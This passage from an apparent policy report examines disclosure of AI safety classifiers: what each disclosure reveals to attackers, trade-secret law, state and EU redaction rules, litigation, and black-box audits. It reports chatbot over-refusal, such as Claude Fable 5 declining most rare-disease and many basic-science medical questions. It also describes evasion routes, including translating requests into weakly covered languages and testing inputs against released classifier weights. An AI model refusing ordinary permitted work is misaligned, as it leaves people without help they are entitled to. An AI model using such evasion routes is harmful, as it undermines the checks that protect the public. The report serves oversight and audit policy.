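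The first condition depends on what the classifier examines. The wording of a request is a weak proxy for what the user intends. The answer is a stronger proxy for harm, because an answer that helps someone make a weapon has to contain useful information, even if the request looked innocent. A classifier that scores the answer in the context of the request, like the one Anthropic's researchers built, should therefore be harder to game.

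Cofone and Strandburg prefer replacing an easily gamed proxy to keeping it secret. A software company that selects candidates by the computer magazines they subscribe to has good reason to hide this, since anyone can take out a subscription. If it used grades in programming courses instead, it could publish its rule and might even encourage people to study. They warn that a company can use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide how weak its proxy is.

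The fourth condition separates honest users from attackers. A drug researcher who reads that Fable blocks molecular design, and uses Claude only for the statistics, has adapted honestly, because the remaining requests are outside the blocked area. Someone who still wants help with a weapon and changes only how the request looks is gaming the classifier.

If a classifier wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question, the toxicologist may reword it until it passes. Cofone and Strandburg would probably count this as correcting an error, because the toxicologist gets the result that an accurate classifier would have given. But if the toxicologist shares the wording that worked, it may also help someone with worse intentions.

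### What each kind of information would give away

Saying that a classifier exists tells attackers very little. Anyone planning to misuse a chatbot will expect safeguards, and their first refused request will confirm that these exist. Some attackers may switch to a product with weaker protection, which moves the risk to that product. Only a safeguard that depends on going unnoticed, like Fable's original one for model development, loses much of its effect when people know about it.

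Telling users that a classifier has acted helps attackers learn whether their last attempt worked. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding the model-development safeguard. How much a notice helps depends on the action. Users can already see a refusal, so the label "blocked by a classifier" reveals only which safeguard was responsible. A notice reveals more when the system uses a fallback or quietly weakens its answer. A company can reduce this risk by limiting repeated attempts and reviewing accounts that cause many flags, though attackers may open new accounts.

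Publishing the written definition of harm needs more care. Cofone and Strandburg say that decision-makers should generally disclose what their algorithms try to predict, because the people being assessed can't change that choice. Publishing a summary such as "dual-use virology and toxicology" fits this argument. It helps honest users plan their work and gives an attacker almost no new information.

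The effect of publishing the full rules is harder to judge. They show the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, so an attacker could aim for requests just inside it. If the company has drawn the boundary well, those requests are acceptable and the fourth condition fails. If it has left a gap, publication may help an attacker find it, but may also help an outside expert find and report it. Detailed rules on biological weapons could also reveal which steps experts consider most dangerous, which would be a reason to withhold those passages even if nobody could use them to fool the classifier.

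Publishing overall error rates does little to help people get round a classifier. An attacker can learn from the sensitivity OpenAI published for its GPT-5.6 cybersecurity monitor that the monitor missed about one in five harmful test cases, but not which ones. The figure might help someone choose between products, or between kinds of misuse. A false positive rate is even less useful to an attacker, since it concerns harmless requests. The risk grows as the figures become more detailed. If a company published sensitivity for each language and type of request, an attacker would know where to look first. Similarly, a company can fairly safely describe in general terms how it built its test set, but it would help attackers if it listed the harmful requests that the classifier missed.

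Knowing a classifier's threshold is little use without scores. A user who learns that a classifier acts above 0.7 but never sees a request's score can't tell what to change. Hikri and Rosenfeld's result on hidden cutoffs also suggests that keeping only the threshold secret achieves little, though their model is far simpler than a text classifier. The risk comes from showing the score of each request, because an attacker can then see whether a change has helped even when the request is still blocked. If a product shows scores, publishing the threshold adds a little more risk, because the attacker then knows how far the score still has to fall.

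Publishing a classifier's weights helps people get round it more than any other disclosure. Someone who has the weights can run the classifier privately and test as many changes to an input as they like, without being banned or leaving a record for the company to review. The complexity that Cofone and Strandburg rely on offers less protection here, because a person can search by trial and error without understanding how the model works. Some developers accept this risk, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. It is unclear how much an attacker could learn about the similar but secret monitor in GPT-5.6 by studying that public model.

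The assessments at the two extremes are the most reliable. Disclosing that safeguards exist helps attackers little because they already assume it, while releasing the weights removes nearly every practical limit on searching for mistakes. Publishing overall error rates probably helps little too, since an average doesn't identify any particular mistake. The effects of notices and full definitions are much less certain, because they depend on how many attempts a company allows and how well it has written its rules. To measure these effects, a company could give equally skilled teams the same classifier to attack, show its rules to only some teams, and compare how long they took. Neither the UK institute's trends report nor the theoretical papers include such a test.

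## When should a company's claim to secrecy be overruled?

Companies say that disclosing information about a classifier would help attackers game it or would reveal trade secrets. The trade secret claim depends on whether rivals, rather than attackers, could use the information. Legislators and courts can overrule either claim, but they need a way to tell a good one from an excuse.

### What counts as a trade secret

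US law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its owner guards it. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) points out that almost anything inside an AI company could qualify as a trade secret, including research ideas, failed experiments and the fact that the company is working on some capability. Businesses have claimed trade secrecy for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients, the diversity of their workforce and algorithms that help judges decide sentences. Often nobody tests a claim until it reaches court, so a company risks little by making a weak one.

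Trade secret law forbids misappropriation, such as theft or breach of confidence. It doesn't forbid a rival from discovering the secret independently or working it out by studying a product. A disclosure that a statute requires isn't misappropriation either.

A company has the strongest claim to secrecy over a classifier's weights and training data, because a rival could use them immediately. It also has a reasonable claim over the full written rules, because Anthropic generates training data from such rules and a competitor could do the same. It might have a claim over a testing method too. Hattingh gives the example of an efficient safety test that rivals could copy once they knew its basic idea, so the developer could black out the whole description.

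The threshold is a weaker case. A cutoff of 0.7 on one company's scores means nothing on another's.

The claim to secrecy is weaker still for an error rate. Trade secrecy is usually justified as a way to stop rivals from free-riding on someone else's investment, and OpenAI's rivals can't build a better cybersecurity monitor from knowing that OpenAI's has a sensitivity of 80.6%. A bad figure could help competitors win a company's customers, but the company would be losing sales because customers had learned how good the product was. Under a definition this broad, a court might still take the company's objection seriously.

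The information outsiders most need is often not the best protected. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) argues that even someone who has an algorithm's code may not be able to predict its behavior, and that useful disclosure has to cover the training data, the tests before release and the monitoring afterwards. A company could summarize much of that without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

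### The principal-agent test

The legal test that Cofone and Strandburg proposed in 2026 starts from the principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party acts for another that can't watch it closely. A government office that awards benefits acts for the public. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private lenders and employers also act for the public for some purposes, because laws against discrimination and unfair dealing require them to serve more than their own profit.

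An agent in this position can serve its own interests. It can spend too little on accuracy, since outsiders can't see how much better it could have done, and it can concentrate on preventing the errors that people will notice and blame on it. A police force that buys crime-prediction software will complain when the software misses a crime, but the people the software wrongly flags have no say in the purchase. Secrecy hides these choices, but no company will give that as its reason for secrecy, so it has an incentive to cite gaming or trade secrets whether or not the danger is real.

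Cofone and Strandburg look for evidence of this in a system's errors. They would require developers of important decision-making systems to disclose an "error profile", which gives the rate of each kind of error overall and for different groups of people. (They call a decision positive if it benefits the person, so a wrongly refused loan is a false negative. The equivalent error in a safety classifier is a false positive.) They believe that companies can publish this profile without endangering trade secrets or helping anyone game the system.

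A system that makes few errors of either kind, for every group, probably reflects real investment, and its owner has the best claim to secrecy. If a system makes many errors of both kinds, Cofone and Strandburg see little worth protecting and would usually require extensive disclosure.

For systems in between, they treat two patterns as suspicious: errors that fall mostly on one side, and large differences between groups. Either creates a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the company must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. Regulators or courts could demand the information in stages and restrict the most sensitive parts to an auditor, an agency or a judge. A company that can't produce an error profile fails the minimum standard.

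### Two classifiers under the test

In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. With the lower threshold, the classifier misses 10 of them and flags 49,950 harmless conversations. Almost all of its errors are false positives, so its owner has to explain the imbalance.

The company might answer that the harm is severe. The middle threshold misses 50 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones. Moving to the lower threshold catches 40 more harmful conversations but adds 39,960 false positives, or 999 for each additional catch. The lower threshold therefore makes sense if one miss does at least about 1,000 times as much damage as one mistaken flag. Most people would probably accept that ratio for help with a biological weapon, but few would for insults. To make this argument, the company needs to publish its error rates at two or three thresholds and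 say what a flag triggers, but it doesn't need to publish the classifier's weights.

A company could still conceal underinvestment with this answer, because a better classifier might have reduced both kinds of error. Anthropic released Fable 5's biology classifier before finishing research on a more precise one, and cut fallbacks by about 85% two months later. Under the test, Anthropic would have had to justify the June version. It could have said that waiting would have kept Fable from everyone who doesn't work in biology, and a regulator could then have asked how long the research would take.

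A company that accepts 49,950 false positives to keep its misses down to 10 evidently cares about misses, which makes it more believable when it says that attackers would game its classifier if it were disclosed. Cofone and Strandburg would be more suspicious of a company that tolerates many misses but says it must hide its classifier from attackers.

The test doesn't specify whether to compare errors by count or by rate, and Cofone and Strandburg allow an error profile to contain either numbers or percentages. The choice matters little when half of all loan applicants are creditworthy, but it matters a great deal at the middle threshold, where only one conversation in a thousand is harmful. The classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and misses 5% of harmful ones, so its error rate is higher for harmful conversations. Yet because harmless conversations are so much more common,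 it produces 200 false positives for every miss, and most of its errors fall on innocent users.

They have this problem themselves when they criticize a crime-prediction program for false positives of 99.4% to 99.9%. Those figures are the share of predictions that proved wrong, which depends heavily on the base rate. A law based on the test would have to specify which rates to compare.

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of harmful conversations in English and 20% in Swahili, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones in English and 4% in Swahili. If 95% of conversations are in English, the rest are in Swahili, and harm is equally common in both, the classifier misses 5.75% of harmful conversations overall and wrongly flags 1.15% of harmless ones. These overall rates are close to the English rates, even though Swahili speakers are four times as likely to have a harmless request blocked.

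The gap creates the presumption, but the company may reply that it has few Swahili examples to train on and that getting more would be expensive. Cofone and Strandburg accept that cost can sometimes justify such a gap. They don't think the company should decide this alone, though, because it would pay for the improvement while other people got most of the benefit.

This example also undermines their view that error profiles are always safe to publish. A loan applicant who learns that the lender makes more mistakes about another group can't join that group, but an attacker who learns that a classifier misses more in Swahili can translate a request in seconds. The company could therefore publish its false positive rate for each language and show the miss rates only to an auditor.

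### Objections to the test

The idea that companies act as agents of the public is easier to defend for lenders than for chatbot companies. The law already regulates how lenders choose customers, but no general law entitles anyone to an answer from Claude or ChatGPT, and someone who is refused one can often try another product. The argument is stronger for classifiers whose flags lead to a ban or a police report, and for those that block help with weapons, because their misses put people who never use the product at risk.

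Another objection is that many false positives may be what the public should want when the harm is catastrophic. A well-run weapons classifier could then trigger the presumption as readily as a careless one, so the pattern wouldn't help a regulator tell them apart. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that lopsided errors can be right. They give the example of criminal trials, where it is considered better to free ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. They ask only for a justification, which seems reasonable. But publishing only the false positives could push a company to weaken a justified safeguard, because future victims can't complain the way blocked users can.

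Cofone and Strandburg consider neither gaming nor trade secrecy a plausible reason to hide a low-quality system, but of their rules, this one applies least well to safety classifiers. A classifier that misses a third of harmful weapons requests still stops the other two thirds, and publishing its weights would show attackers how to write requests that it misses. Elsewhere, they allow disclosure to an oversight body alone when publication would make gaming significantly easier. That limited disclosure seems right for a bad safety classifier, even if its owner has done little to deserve secrecy.

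A company usually calculates its own error profile, on test cases it chose. Epic's accuracy figure for its sepsis model looked respectable because Epic identified cases by billing codes, and a classifier's owner could hide a suspicious pattern by picking easier Swahili examples. Cofone and Strandburg would require companies to publish their methods along with the results. That would let readers discount a weak test, but they still couldn't run a better one.

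For safety classifiers, the presumption in favor of disclosure works best as a duty to explain. Regulators have good grounds to demand overall error rates, the definition of harm used to calculate them, and the company's reasons for how it balances blocking harmless requests against missing harmful ones. Even a poor explanation isn't good grounds for publishing the classifier's weights or lists of requests it missed.

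### What current laws let companies redact

Three US states require large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but let them decide what to redact. The laws are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European Union covers content moderation in the Digital Services Act and general-purpose models in the AI Act. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the AI Act's rules for those models.

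| Law | What a company may withhold from the public | Who can check the redactions | Are safety classifiers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | No reviewer named in the redaction clause | Only as protection against catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | No reviewer named in the redaction clause | Only as protection against catastrophic risk |
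| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | A private auditor, from 2028 | Only as protection against catastrophic risk |
| EU Digital Services Act | In the largest platforms' risk and audit reports: confidential information, security weaknesses, and details that could harm users or public security | The European Commission and a national regulator | Yes for content that users post, less clearly for a chatbot's answers |
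| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, for the most powerful models |

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. Both require a developer that removes information to describe what kind and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the removal, and to keep the complete version for five years.

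Neither state's redaction clause assigns anyone to read the unredacted version. The law firm Akerman noted that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to publish a compliant document, and could presumably request the stored copy in such a case. An earlier draft of the New York law, which Hattingh examined, expressly let state officials request the unredacted text. The amended act instead creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and provides for further rules, which could restore that power.

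Illinois goes further. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and show it the unredacted versions of everything published under the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer pays the auditor, but can't tie payment to the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same duties to justify redactions and keep the originals for five years.

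The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, so the developer's redactions may get little attention. Hattingh, writing about a draft with a similar audit, doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to contest a debatable trade secret claim. The developer also sends the state's emergency management agency and attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private firm may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

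These state laws cover only some classifiers. All three define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A biological-weapons classifier helps prevent such an incident, but a self-harm classifier addresses harms outside the definition. New York requires a developer to summarize its risk assessments and explain in detail how it applies "mitigations", which would include a weapons classifier, but it doesn't require a sensitivity figure. A company could therefore describe its classifier in general terms and leave out the error rates without having to redact anything.

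The Digital Services Act requires more disclosure about error rates. All but the smallest online services that moderate users' content must report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, which would expose a gap like the one in the Swahili example if it occurred in a language such as Maltese. These platforms also publish risk assessments and audit reports. They may remove confidential passages, but must send regulators the complete versions with their reasons for each removal. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of the same trend towards outside verification.

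Legislators wrote the act for material that users post, such as videos and comments. A classifier that scores a chatbot's own answers doesn't fit neatly into the act's definition of content moderation, although Anthropic publishes a transparency report under the act. The act is also vague about what counts as "indicators of accuracy", so two companies could report figures that aren't comparable.

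The code of practice under the AI Act addresses classifiers more directly by listing the filtering of a model's inputs and outputs among possible safeguards. Developers that sign the code describe their safeguards in a report to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials can therefore see what a company has removed from the public version, but outsiders depend on those officials to object.

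### Could a law require more?

Hattingh proposes two changes to the state laws. First, a developer could no longer cite trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the safeguards against it, though it could still redact details that would endanger public safety or national security. Second, the attorney general could challenge a redaction after giving the company a chance to defend it or suggest another way of informing the public. Both changes have precedents. California's environmental law already exempts some health and safety data from trade secrecy, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition for a review of a company's secrecy claim.

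The main legal obstacle is the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Court held that publishing data the company submitted under a promise of secrecy would be a taking, but publishing data it submitted after the law changed to remove that promise would not. Yoo reads the case as a broad warning that the government may have to pay whenever it passes on a secret algorithm. Hattingh puts more weight on what the company could reasonably expect.

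On Hattingh's reading, the timing of a disclosure law matters. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had long been able to keep them secret. The current AI laws protect trade secrets without any exception for the public interest, so a developer's argument that it relied on that protection may grow stronger each year. This matters mainly for weights, training data and detailed methods. It is doubtful that a sensitivity figure is a trade secret, so a law requiring companies to disclose it would be much easier to defend.

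### Disclosure through the courts

In a lawsuit, an American court can order a company to disclose trade secrets that no statute requires it to publish. If the information is relevant and the other side needs it, a judge will commonly require the company to hand it over under a protective order, which limits who may see it, often to the opposing lawyers and their experts. The judge can also read especially sensitive material in private.

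The EU's highest court ruled similarly in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit score. The scoring firm couldn't refuse to explain the decision merely by citing trade secrets. It had to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the woman's right to an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy. That right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it might help someone who has lost an account but probably not someone whose single request Claude declined.

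Lawsuits against OpenAI show what litigation could reveal about a safety classifier. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued the company in California. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 with scores above 90%. They also allege that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its protections. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either account against them. Neither account is a court finding. Other families have brought similar cases.

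The flag counts are allegations, and they may not show what OpenAI's live system recorded at the time, because anyone with a copy of the conversations could produce such scores afterwards with OpenAI's free classifier. To establish what the live system recorded, the parents would need OpenAI's internal logs. They would also need to know which threshold applied and what a flag was supposed to trigger, because a system can detect a danger correctly and still do nothing about it. A published sensitivity figure would not provide any of this information, but a court can order OpenAI to disclose it.

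Litigation discloses information slowly and incompletely. It usually begins after somebody has been hurt, a protective order may keep the evidence from everyone outside the case, and a settlement can end the case before a judge rules on any of it. One user's records also can't show how often the classifier gives high scores to people in no danger, such as novelists or worried friends. A court would need that rate to judge whether OpenAI should have intervened at a lower score.

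## How much can outsiders learn by testing the product?

A black-box audit tests a system only through its inputs and outputs. Anyone with an account can send requests to an AI product and count how many it blocks, without seeing the classifier's weights, rules or threshold. The University of Michigan researchers similarly judged Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. But they worked for a hospital that ran the model and held the patients' records. Someone testing a chatbot's safeguards has to find or write the test cases and often guess from the wording of a reply what the product did.

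### From test cases to error rates

An audit starts with cases that the auditor already knows how the classifier should treat. The auditor uses harmless cases to measure false positives and harmful ones to measure misses. Many auditors reuse public, hand-labelled collections. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used four collections of hateful and harmless comments to test five services that websites use to screen what their users post. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) wanted text that nobody would expect a filter to block, so they asked chatbots to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues.

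The auditor sends every case with the same settings and instructions. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), which sets out methods for auditing how chatbots handle election questions, recommends sending each prompt at least twice.

For each request, the auditor records whether the product answered, refused, returned an error or switched to another model. Dai and colleagues read the first batch of replies from each chatbot, listed the phrases that signalled a refusal, such as "I can't repeat", and searched for them in later batches. GPT-5 sometimes returned an error message that mentioned "safety reasons" but did not appear in OpenAI's documentation. Other refusals had no obvious connection to safety. In its first run, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 166 pages and gave length as the reason for 103 of them, although it repeated many longer texts.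 In later runs, the researchers shortened such pages and tried again, counting a page as refused only if the second attempt also failed.

How an auditor counts refusals can greatly change the result. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models could judge if biological sequences were dangerous, using 844 records. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37.6% of the harmless ones. If the auditor leaves refusals out, the model's false positive rate is 0.0% and its sensitivity is 2.4%. Counting each refusal as a flag raises those figures to 37.6% and 83.2%. That method makes sense for measuring what users experience, because the kind of refusal doesn't matter to a biologist who gets no answer, while leaving refusals out makes sense for measuring the model's judgement.

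The auditor then calculates the error rates for each group and repeats the test after updates. Dai and colleagues automated this process, testing the chatbots every two weeks and OpenAI's free moderation classifier every week. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across systems. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The researchers could date both changes but couldn't tell whether the company had changed a rule, a filter or the model itself.

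### Error rates in moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives their results for two of the four collections. Civil Comments contains long comments with explicit hate, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus contains posts in which the hate is often only implied. Half the examples in each are harmless.

| Service | Explicit hate: harmless comments flagged | Explicit hate: hateful comments missed | Implied hate: harmless posts flagged | Implied hate: hateful posts missed |
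|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (owned by Google's parent company) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

A service's error rate depends on which comments it is tested on. OpenAI's classifier missed a quarter of the hateful comments in one collection and more than half in the other, so a company could make its product look much better or worse by choosing the test. Most services were better at ranking hateful comments above harmless ones than their error rates suggest, so badly placed thresholds probably caused some of the mistakes. The OpenAI row also describes an earlier version of the classifier, since the name of the current free one dates it to September 2024, a month after these tests ended.

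The results for particular groups were sometimes far worse. In a collection of mostly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless. To find out why, the researchers took neutral sentences and changed only the name of the group. They concluded that the services often treat a word such as "black" as a sign of hate.

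Changing only the group name also keeps other differences between test sentences from skewing the result. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers held the wording fixed, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false positives involved reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group now use among themselves, and the test set had such sentences for only some groups. Gaps between groups in missed hate speech mostly remained under the same check. An auditor who published the raw difference would have overstated how much GLM reacts to the group itself, though people who use reclaimed slurs would still have their posts blocked.

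In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on reclaimed slurs, using 300 posts, each labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black people. One of them was OpenAI's free classifier. Outsiders can read its definitions of hate and harassment but don't know its threshold, so they can't tell whether a mistake comes from the definitions or the threshold. With only 100 posts for each slur, a measured error rate of 20% could be about eight percentage points too high or too low.

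### Error rates in a chatbot's filters

The most detailed outside test of Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards began as a test of its medical knowledge. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight sets of questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. They published the paper in July, before Anthropic rewrote its biology rules.

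| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench (diagnosis of rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Fable refused almost none of the questions in the other two sets, both about radiology. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text-only set.

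The refusals were concentrated in basic science. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable refused came from the first stage of the licensing exam, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. These shares imply that Fable refused about 30% of the first-stage questions and 3% of the later, more clinical ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

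Okonkwo and colleagues could not determine which safeguard had acted. They expected refused questions to go to Claude Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's launch announcement described, but Fable was the recorded model for all 1,945 refusals. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, suggests that this happened because software using Fable has to ask for the fallback with each request. When the researchers in that study asked for it, Fable handled 72.4% of the trials alone, Opus 4.8 handled 12.9% alone, and both models worked on the rest. Okonkwo and colleagues also received the stop signal that Anthropic's documentation associates with its classifiers, and Anthropic had said that the biology classifier it launched in June covered nearly the whole subject. The classifier was therefore probably responsible, but the replies don't prove it.

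Outsiders can learn from testing much more easily when a blocked request produces a distinctive error message. *MobileCybench* (2026) asked coding agents to find security flaws in mobile apps and counted the runs in which Claude Code returned its fixed message for requests blocked by Anthropic's systems. The message appeared in 25.0% of runs with Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of runs with Opus 5. Some agents continued after a block, and agents still found a flaw in seven of the 42 affected Opus 5 runs.

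These blocks may not be errors under Anthropic's definition of a false positive, which depends on its written rules. Outsiders who haven't read the full rules can measure how often a product blocks questions they consider harmless, which may be what users care about, but they can't check the company's own false positive rate.

### How many requests does an audit need?

The number of cases depends on how rare the errors are and how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

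*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

To estimate a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, an auditor needs 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500, harmless cases. The auditor would expect about 95 false positives among them.

In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations in English and 4% in Swahili. An auditor would need about 420 harmless requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the Swahili rate were 1.5%, the auditor would need about 7,700 in each for the same chance. A small audit can therefore detect gross unfairness but will usually miss moderate unfairness.

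Measuring misses takes fewer test cases, but those cases are much harder to get. An auditor needs about 460 harmful requests to estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within two points. Writing 460 realistic requests for help with biological weapons takes expertise, and the finished list would be dangerous to share. Even if a classifier stops all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. That limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for a different kind.

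When a safeguard rarely intervenes, an auditor may only want to see it happen once. If the safeguard acts on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random requests never trigger it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Anthropic expected its hidden model-development safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, the chance of never triggering it falls to 5% after about 10,000 requests. This estimate assumes that the requests resemble the product's real traffic, which outsiders don't have. An auditor who sent only machine-learning tasks would need far fewer requests, but one who sent only unrelated requests, such as for recipes, might never trigger the safeguard.

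The calculation also assumes that the intervention is visible. Suppose a hidden safeguard cuts a model's success on certain tasks from 80% to 60%. An auditor who knew which tasks to try, and could compare the model with a copy that lacked the safeguard, would need about 80 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. An auditor who sent random requests would be looking for a fall of 0.006 percentage points in the average success rate, far too small to find.

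All these figures assume that the cases are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions provide much less information than 10,000 separate questions.

### Permission to test, and somewhere to report

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that researchers who tested a model's safeguards could have their accounts suspended, often without a proper appeal. Some companies offered a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue people who look for flaws in good faith, but these promises were too weak to remove the legal risk. Most of the developers also said too little about when they changed their models and filters for anyone to repeat a test reliably.

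Much of this was still true in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Both have reported flaws to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for such companies. They write that trying to obtain harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and that existing safe harbours may not apply because security programmes often exclude jailbreaks.

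OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted into the programmes and sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has fixed. The companies grade the reports themselves, using criteria researchers can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

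Some secrecy is reasonable, since a jailbreak published before the company has fixed it could help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period. Anthropic already does something similar for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

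Researchers may soon also have an independent channel for reporting flaws. In July 2026, a group from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. FLARE-AI will work only if AI companies respond to the reports.

These obstacles mostly affect the study of misses, the harmful requests a classifier fails to catch. Okonkwo and colleagues could publish every refusal rate because they asked exam questions, which hardly anyone would call misuse. A researcher who finds that a weapons classifier misses one request in ten may have broken the terms of use to find this out, or may have agreed not to publish it.

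### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that auditors need to do more than send a system inputs and read its outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so this kind of testing can show that failures exist but can't guarantee that there are none. Auditors also can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. And a developer that knows the test cases can correct the product's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to have a model's weights and internal activity, along with documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

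The argument about guarantees is weaker for ordinary error rates than for attacks. A random sample of harmless requests can give a good estimate of the false positive rate, but a random sample probably won't contain the unusual inputs that attackers search for to get past the classifier. Outsiders also have trouble separating a classifier's effects from those of the rest of the system, as the uncertainty over Fable's refusals shows, but a company could largely solve this problem by reporting which safeguard acted.

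Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much extra access helps auditors. They trained thousands of small classifiers and varied the access, number of queries and computing power given to simulated auditors. Some of the auditors had to estimate the difference in a classifier's average output between two groups. With enough computing power, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For this task, a regulator could reasonably give an auditor more queries instead of the weights.

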